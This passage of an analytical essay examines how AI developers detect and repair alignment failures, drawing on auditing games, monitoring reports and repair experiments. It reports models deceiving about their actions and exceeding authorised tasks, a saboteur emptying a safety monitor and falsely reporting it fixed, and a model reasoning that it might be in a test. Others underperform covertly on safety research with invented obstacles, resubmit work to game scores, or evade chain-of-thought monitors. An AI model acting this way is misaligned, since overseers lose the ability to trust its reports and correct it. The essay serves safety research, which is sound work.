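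OpenAI went through one round of such a loop in late 2026. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new version can easily be worse than the last even when the last was an improvement.

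OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems. This left little time to train a leading model from scratch, so GPT-6.2 probably shares a lot with the version that failed. It could still be safe, since OpenAI may have learned from the failure what to change. But it was probably more a repair than an independent second attempt, so its safety depends on how well such repairs work.

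### How well do repairs work on known failures?

The best evidence so far on r for retraining is encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to repair ten known faults in language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

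Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the new model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents could see each other's scores and continued until they stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and they could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also counted as a failure if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

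Chen and colleagues then tried the winning methods on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The repaired model did better than the original on all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and for almost every fault they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a program that tries to provoke such behaviour through long simulated conversations. This is close to what MacDermott recommended, since the final tests played no part in training. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

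The agents also did well against people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high partly by luck.

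We can't conclude that r is close to 1, because mitigating a fault only means reducing it, and often much of it remains. In two sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Most of the faulty models were also very small by current standards, with between two and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

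In a further experiment on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the model that Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples, which suggests that some repairs may be quick even on a leading model. But in this experiment the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the 65% doesn't come from an independent test, unlike the earlier Petri results.

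Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent submitted the same model again to try for a better score by chance. Human developers could make this mistake without meaning to. If a test's errors are random, a bad model with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Repeating a test until the model passes therefore removes much of the test's value.

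The biggest limit is that all ten faults the agents worked on already had good benchmarks, so an agent could tell within an hour or so whether an idea had helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no target to work towards when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier version of the work had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the newer title describes the results better. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an earlier project, also used an automated agent to reduce known faults, including sycophancy and political bias.

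A developer with a fallback plan will often be in a worse position, because it may have noticed the failure through a handful of strange transcripts. It would first have to turn these into a test that reliably produces the behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose automating this step, and the practical value of their result may depend largely on whether that works.

### Repairs that hide the fault

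Another group of experiments began with a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model, meaning they gave it extra training, on computer code with security holes. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is convenient for studying repairs because they can produce it at will.

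Early results made retraining look like an easy repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned an OpenAI model on insecure code, which made it misbehave, and then on good examples. About 200 good examples completely removed the misbehaviour in their tests. Even harmless material unrelated to alignment could have this effect.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests. But even after all 10,000 examples, they could still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code, which resembled the original bad training.

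The same pattern appeared in models trained on a mixture of good and bad data from the start. One model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the same OpenAI model was trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad data, compared with less than 0.4% on the ordinary test questions.

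This is a serious problem for the retraining loop, because a developer will naturally check a repair with the test that revealed the fault. If the repair removes the behaviour only in the situations that the test covers, the model passes while the fault remains, and the developer no longer knows about it. In the formula, s for a repaired model can be much lower than s for a new one, and at s = 0 the loop gives no protection. An estimate of r from the same test will also be too high. Dubiński and colleagues don't regard such repairs as worthless, since they often reduce misbehaviour even when the prompt resembles the bad data. Developers can also write tests that imitate the original training, but only if they know how the fault arose.

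The speed of these repairs may be a reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), about 40 examples sharply reduced misalignment. But the safe examples were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers had corrected for such differences, they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They suspect that both the misalignment and the repair are brittle and depend on superficial features of the data.

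Going back to an earlier version may be more dependable than retraining to remove the fault. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that a model trained on insecure code became misaligned after 40 steps, but the version from step 8 had already learned the task and was still aligned. In some other cases, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment meant keeping only 75 to 87% of the progress on the task. Rolling back avoids the risk that new training will hide the fault, but the developer must have saved the earlier version and be able to tell that it is sound. It doesn't help if the fault was there from the beginning.

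### Failing test after test

All of these experiments concern faults that somebody knew how to produce or measure. Some alignment researchers expect that a careful project building a very capable system would have a harder time, because its models would keep failing their tests and nobody would know how to fix the underlying problem. The project might then lose its lead to a less careful competitor, ignore some of the tests, or keep patching each fault as it appeared until a model passed only because the tests missed its remaining faults.

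*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways a project that hands alignment research to AI systems could fail even if none of them sabotages the work. In the first, people and AI systems find no solution and know that they have failed. In the second, they miss errors in the research and wrongly believe that they have succeeded. The paper focuses on these undetected errors and argues that they are likely because much alignment research is hard to check. Developers who know they have failed can end up wrongly believing they have succeeded if they keep patching a model until it passes.

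How likely a project is to get stuck depends largely on how much the developer can learn about the cause from a failed test. If a test shows only that a finished model is misaligned, the developer knows to try something else, but not what to try. An accurate test that the developer can run throughout training is far more useful, because it shows roughly when the fault appeared, and the developer can go back to that point and look for what changed.

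The results from Chen and colleagues count against the most pessimistic version of this view. They suggest developers with a good measure and quick feedback may not need to understand a fault very well, because a search through about a hundred methods will often find one that helps. But the search was fast because each attempt took half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that evaluating each attempt would then take many long runs. At two weeks per attempt, 150 attempts in a row would take nearly six years.

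A developer might see a fault like that clearly and still be unable to repair it for a long time. The trigger would have worked, but r for retraining would be close to zero. Pausing would then be a better fallback, because a developer can stop using a model without knowing how to fix it.

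## How often are alignment failures detected today?

A developer's own records contain only the failures that somebody noticed, so the developer can't use them to estimate s, the chance that somebody notices a failure when one exists. A company that found twelve failures last year can't tell from that count whether it missed one or a hundred others.

### Planting faults and counting the finds

Researchers get around this by planting flaws themselves. One team trains a flaw into a model, and a team of auditors, who don't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. The share of planted flaws that the auditors find estimates s. If some of the models have no flaw, the share of those that the auditors flag estimates f, the false alarm rate. An estimate of s means little without f, since an auditor who flags every model never misses a flawed one.

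Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered it. That is encouraging, but a test of four teams on one model mostly shows how much teams differ, and it doesn't show how many kinds of fault a good team would catch.

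Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer, and there are few experts to recruit. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). One agent solved the hidden-goal game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many copies run in parallel raised this to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since the team had also used the game while developing them.

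Another of their agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify those behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One behaviour was favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models to deny it, which produced 56 models.

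The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

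These averages combine very different results. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training to deny it. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training to deny it. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points for this second group. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group's faults are more like those of future leading models.

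Detection also depended on the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the agent recognised an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17. In one group of models, it spotted a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, while several tools raised that to 14 or 15. In cases like this, the auditor missed available evidence because it had looked in the wrong way.

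Extra evidence sometimes made the audits worse. When the agent received summaries of Petri's simulated conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9%, because it followed the leads in the summaries and explored less on its own. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. So s depends on how the auditor interprets the evidence as well as on the test.

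It is hard to know whether a real audit would find more or fewer faults than these rates suggest. The benchmark generously allows the auditor ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and it doesn't measure false alarms because every model had a planted fault. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. But a developer examining its most important model would use a stronger auditor, give it much more time, and have people check its work.

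### A rehearsal of a real audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of the five models. A researcher who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

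He got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, had emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it was fixed.

The automated part of the audit did much less well without the researcher, and its scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but this evidence was lost when the program averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some other odd behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A developer that reads only the summary to save time could therefore miss most of the saboteurs it expects to catch.

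This game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the two sound models behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells. If they had behaved as well, auditors could have identified the saboteurs by their scores. But the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

### When the auditors suspect everyone

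Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This could be dangerous because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A team drawn mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag, but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

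The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and flagged all three sound models. So s was one half and f was 1, which made a flag, if anything, a sign that the model was sound. They then got another 80 person-hours, were also allowed to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full ability. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, which is why it worked poorly as a detector. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, which a developer can do without first detecting it.

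The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' study may have been unusually hard to catch, because the team trained them specifically to fool the auditors. A model that came to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist the training that worked on these models. The team says that ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

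### Why a clean result says little without s

If an audit finds nothing wrong, the chance that the model is misaligned anyway is the same as for the first model to pass in a retraining loop. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, a clean audit lowers the risk from 20% to 0.3% if s = 0.99, but only to 10% if s = 0.6. With s = 0.22, the rate for the hardest group in AuditBench, the risk is still about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If s is no higher than f, a clean result does not lower the risk.

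The same problem affects benchmark scores. Suppose an automated grader rates a model's behaviour as acceptable in 97% of test scenarios and never marks a good answer as bad. If the grader catches 99% of bad answers, the true rate of bad behaviour in those scenarios is about 3%. If it catches 60%, the true rate is 5%. That correction is fairly small. It would be more serious if the scenarios didn't bring out the fault, as happened with the model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes.

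Developers need to report a test's pass rate alongside the share of deliberately faulty models that the same test would catch. They could also plant progressively weaker versions of each fault to learn how weak a fault must be for the test to miss it.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect score in an auditing game leaves a good deal of doubt when the game is small. Let m be the true miss rate, so m = 1 − s. If the auditors' successes are independent, the chance that they catch all n planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

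(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If auditors catch all of 30 planted faults, they may still be missing up to 10% of such faults, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single miss among the 30 raises the bound to about 15%. Showing that the detection rate s is at least 0.99 takes about 300 planted faults without a miss, and showing at least 0.999 takes about 3,000. The retraining loop needed a detection rate of roughly 0.999 when nine in ten attempts produced a misaligned model.

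The published games are much smaller. The table gives the lowest sensitivity compatible with each result at the same confidence level. These values come from the exact calculation because the approximation fails for such small numbers.

| Game | Successes | s could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and agent together | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 37% |
| Hidden-goal game of 2025, human teams | 3 of 4 teams | 25% |
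| Bricken and colleagues, conversation agent | 7 of 10 behaviours | 39% |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training the models | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3% |

The false alarm rate is similarly uncertain. Treutlein's auditor flagged neither of the two sound models, but even an auditor that wrongly flags 78% of sound models would flag neither one time in twenty.

AuditBench has many more runs, but they are not independent in the way the rule requires. Sixteen audits of one model show how consistent the auditor is, and four models with the same planted behaviour have a lot in common. The effective sample size for estimating how many kinds of fault an auditor would catch is closer to 14, the number of planted behaviours, than to the thousands of runs. Even a larger set of planted faults would not bound how often an auditor misses kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

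The rule also applies to a single model's behaviour. If 2,100 test conversations contain no sabotage, the model may still commit sabotage in about one conversation in 700. At that rate, a million similar conversations would include more than 1,400 cases.

### Models that recognise tests

All this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use. If it can tell the two apart, it could behave well only in tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. In Treutlein's game, one of the saboteurs was ordered to release another model without authorisation. Before refusing, it wrote in its reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. The refusal itself looked perfect, so the auditor could recognise the danger only from the written reasoning.

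Tests are often easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri's transcripts passed for real use of a coding assistant. In audits for reward hacking, the average "realism win rate" was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when they gave Petri instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The models didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic tests, which is some evidence that they weren't hiding this particular fault when tests were easier to recognise.

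Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. He suspects that the earlier model often recognised tests without mentioning it. If he is right, counting the times a model says "this looks like a test" underestimates how often models recognise tests.

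### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers have come to rely on reading a model's chain of thought, and this is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. According to the news site Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on a test of how well a model can control what its reasoning contains, up from 16.1% for Sol.

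When OpenAI told Astra to avoid its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past the monitors. These results come mostly from experiments in which OpenAI asked for the evasion, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

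Falling sensitivity also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be right, since other tests pointed the same way. But the number of flags depends on both the amount of misbehaviour and the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to measure the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model.

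Monitors can miss failures that nobody planted. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was described as capabilities work.

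Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, said there was no evidence that the model's behavior was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided openly refusing them. Either way, people caught a failure that the monitors had missed because they knew what good work looked like. They might have missed it too in a field where they couldn't judge the work.

### How developers argue that they would have noticed

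Anthropic sets out its reasoning most explicitly. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that experience with earlier models and the way this one was trained make dangerous hidden goals unlikely, that the alignment assessment found no such goals, and that the model was not capable of undermining that assessment.

The last part serves as an estimate of s. Anthropic supports it partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. This argument is reasonable for a model that often makes mistakes, since a long deception gives it many chances to slip. But the argument weakens as models become more reliable, and developers are working hard to make them so.

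Another argument for low risk compares a new model with one already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, observes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. This comparison saves a lot of repeated work, but if the tests missed a fault in Fable 5, they would probably miss it in Opus 5 too, and the comparison would not reveal it.

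By September Anthropic had become less confident. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating for the next version, Mythos 5.2, was still low, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its rating, but it did so because of a series of incidents, and a developer would rather not depend on incidents for this information.

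An outside reviewer can catch weak reasoning in such a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication. A review of this kind can't raise s by much, because the reviewers don't examine the model and so can't find a fault that Anthropic's own tests missed.

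OpenAI puts more emphasis on monitoring its models as they work. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes read the model's internal activity, another model reviews its actions, AI agents investigate suspicious cases, and people respond. Such a system can be much cheaper to run than having a strong reviewer read everything. But if a cheap layer decides what the later ones see, the whole system cannot be more sensitive than that layer.

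OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and samples of its current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only failures that somebody caught, so a monitor's score on them may be too high. Simulated attacks, like planted faults, avoid this problem but cover only what someone thought to simulate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where they fall short, including when models recognise tests.

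Using several methods helps less if they have the same blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of Anthropic's assessments, objects that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family as the one they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique adds that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but that its objections don't show the model to be unsafe.

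### A rough range for s

The ranges below are judgement-based estimates for a careful developer in late 2026 that uses automated audits, has people read the worst transcripts, and keeps false alarms rare enough that it can act on alerts. The last column applies each range to the running example, with p = 0.2, t = 0.8, a = 0.8 and r = 0.9. Without a fallback, the risk in that example would be 0.2.

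| Type of failure | s | Risk of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open misbehaviour that recurs in ordinary use | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| A hidden habit or goal that the model denies when asked | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| A behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances, in a model that conceals it well | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Deliberate underperformance, or misbehaviour only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

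The top row is based mainly on Treutlein's three saboteurs and on how easily AuditBench's agent recognised behaviours that show up in ordinary conversation. The two middle rows are based on the hidden-goal game and the spread of results within AuditBench, with the figures adjusted upwards because a developer would use a stronger auditor. The bottom row is the least certain. Taylor's auditors caught one in two sandbaggers, but only while flagging every sound model, so s would have been lower at a false alarm rate a developer could accept.

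The value of 0.7 in the original example is therefore plausible when a competent team is looking for a hidden habit, but probably too high when the model is good at concealment. An auditing game with a few hundred varied faults and an equal number of sound models would narrow these ranges considerably.

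## Are the worst failures also the hardest to notice?

The estimates of s for late 2026 range from 0.05 for some kinds of failure to 0.95 for others, so an average doesn't show which failures the developer misses.

Suppose that a thousand failures occur. Nine hundred are open, and somebody notices each of these with probability 0.95. The other hundred are hidden, and somebody notices each with probability 0.1. The average sensitivity is

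0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865,

which sounds respectable. But of the 135 missed failures, 45 are open and 90 are hidden, so the hidden tenth accounts for two thirds of the misses. The developer would get the opposite impression from its own records, which would contain 855 open failures and only 10 hidden ones.

The average is even more misleading if hidden failures do more harm. Say that an open failure does one unit of harm and a hidden one does ten. The thousand failures would then do 1,900 units if nobody noticed any of them, and the missed ones do 45 + 900 = 945. The developer notices 86.5% of the failures but prevents at most half of the harm. In general,

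average missed harm = h̄ × (1 − s̄) − cov(h, s),

where h is the harm a failure would do, the bars mark averages, and cov is the covariance, which is negative when worse failures are harder to notice. Here the first term is about 0.26 units per failure, and the covariance adds another 0.69.

A developer could raise the average sensitivity to 0.91 by catching every open failure, or by catching 55% of the hidden ones instead of 10%. Either way, the misses fall from 135 to 90, but the first improvement leaves 900 units of harm and the second leaves 495. The first is probably much easier, and a developer that reports only its average would get the same credit for either.

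These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how common hidden failures are. Hidden failures make up most of the misses once they exceed about 5% of all failures. If they were only 1% of all failures, they would make up 15% of the misses.

### Visible problems get fixed

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives a reason to expect the worst failures to be hidden. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if AI developers can see the problems with their systems, they can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. So if AI does cause a catastrophe, this process has probably failed somewhere, and people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways it can fail.

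This argument concerns what a catastrophe would look like, not how likely one is. It also assumes that developers act on the problems they notice and that their repairs work. If only 70% of noticed failures were successfully repaired, about 300 open failures and 93 hidden ones would remain in the example. Most of the remaining failures would then be easy to notice, but the hidden ones would still do more harm in total if each were ten times as bad as an open one.

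### How problems stay out of sight

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors. Customers then have the same trouble as before, but more and more faults go unseen. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to a rater, including mistakes that raters tend to overlook. The model doesn't have to be clever for this to happen. Organisations create such incentives all the time, and Wentworth thinks we have survived them because humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities.

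He accepts that this kind of training also fixes some problems. In the example, fixing an open failure removes a 0.05 chance of a miss, while turning an open failure into a hidden one raises the chance of a miss from 0.05 to 0.9. To avoid increasing the number of missed failures, the training therefore has to fix at least 17 open failures for each one it hides. If it fixes 800 of the 900 open failures and hides 50 others, the total number of failures drops from 1,000 to 200, but the number of missed failures rises from 135 to about 138.

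A problem can also stay hidden because nobody asks about it. In Wentworth's next example, a user asks a future language model for a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world. The model would have told anyone who asked that the generator can easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody did. More testing doesn't help if the problem never appears in the tests. For failures like this, s is near zero until somebody thinks of the right question and may then be near one, so an afternoon spent looking for new questions could be worth more than another month of the existing tests.

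Developers could ask an AI system which questions to ask, but they might not be able to check its answers. Wentworth compares developers in this position to a medieval lord whose enemy knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees only a man running water through dung and mixing what comes out with coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right, and to test the warning he would have to follow a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he may not trust. If he acts on every strange warning, his false alarm rate will be very high, and if he ignores them all, his sensitivity will be zero. Finding better advisers is also hard, because it takes expertise to recognise an expert.

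The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that in nearly every field it is much easier to check an idea than to come up with it. The lord is an extreme case, since he lacks centuries of chemical knowledge. A developer checking the work of a model slightly better than the last one is in a stronger position, at least for now.

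Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory engine test would have revealed the harm lead was doing to people's minds, which became apparent only after decades of widespread use. Wentworth also quotes a scenario of Christiano's in which institutions keep getting better at whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for example, reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safe by hiding police failures. Christiano thinks there might be no moment at which most people agree that things have gone wrong.

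Gradual failures are a problem for a fallback plan, because somebody has to decide that a failure has occurred. Suppose that bad behaviour becomes 2% more common with each version of a model, and that the developer investigates any rise of more than 5% over the previous version. It will never investigate, and after 20 versions the behaviour will be 49% more common. If it compared each version with the original instead, it would start investigating at the third. Comparing with the original is worth doing, but it works only while the developer is measuring the right thing, and in Christiano's scenario the measurements get worse too.

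### When the failure itself defeats the test

In these four examples, the fault does not work against the tests, but in deceptive alignment it does. If a model has aims its developers would reject, and understands that they would retrain it if they knew, those aims give it a reason to pass the tests. The same cause raises p and lowers s.

If a model is faking good behaviour, training and tests based on its behaviour can both fail at once. Dung and Mai's concern about methods with shared weaknesses therefore also applies to a method and its tests.

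The formula allows for this, since s applies only to actual failures. The difficulty is in estimating s. Suppose that half of a developer's models can't tell a test from real use. They fail with probability 0.1, and the developer notices 90% of those failures. The other half can tell the difference, and they fail with probability 0.3, of which the developer notices 30%. Averaged over models, p is 0.2 and s is 0.6, which suggests that 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the models fail unnoticed. The true figure is

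0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.11,

because most of the failures are in the models that are good at hiding them. Among actual failures, s is only 0.45. Auditors who planted equal numbers of flaws in the two kinds of model would report 0.6.

### Does iteration either work or fail?

Critics objected that Wentworth had set up a false dichotomy. They said that iteration can work more or less well, and that survival may depend on whether it works well enough. Human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might still help a project succeed if developers don't rely on it too heavily.

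Wentworth replied that ordinary business already provides a lot of iteration. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies retrain their models to fix the problems. He argued that extra research on human feedback therefore matters only if this ordinary effort would fall just short, which he considered very unlikely. His critics thought such cases could be common. Feedback methods might work only because researchers had developed them in advance, or early failures might lead researchers to better methods. When they pressed him, Wentworth said he was nearly certain that relying on iteration would fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

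In the example, the dispute is about how sensitivity varies from one failure to another. Wentworth's argument fits a case with two separate groups of failures, one with s at 0.95 and the other at 0.1. If s is instead spread evenly between 0.73 and 1, the average is still 0.865, but the tenth of failures that are hardest to detect account for only 19% of the misses, and ordinary improvements in testing help with almost all failures.

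AuditBench's detection rates support the critics, since they look more like a spread than two groups. However, researchers chose the behaviours it tests, so it can't include the faults Wentworth worries about most, which are those nobody has thought of.

### One critical attempt and many earlier ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a failure would be fatal. He thinks people might solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that we are not on course to solve it in the time we have.

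Christiano agrees that there is a critical attempt, but argues that developers can learn about alignment before it by building small models of alignment failures and experimenting on them. They can also study deception in advance, and if they solve it, the problems it was hiding become visible. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, also distinguishes needing to get the critical attempt right from being unable to learn enough from lower-stakes cases. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later reply to such critics, quotes Sam Marks's point that AI systems may try to deceive us before they are good at it, "giving us some chances to iterate".

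These critics can accept that some failures are hidden, but they dispute the 0.1 chance of detecting them. If practice on clumsy deceivers raised it to 0.5, the number of misses in the example would fall from 135 to 95, and the missed harm from 945 units to 545. This seems to me the best reason for optimism in the debate, because it gives developers something to do. But it depends on how they respond to the clumsy cases. If they simply train the visible deception away, they may or may not fix 17 cases for each one they hide, but either way they will have lost some of their best evidence.

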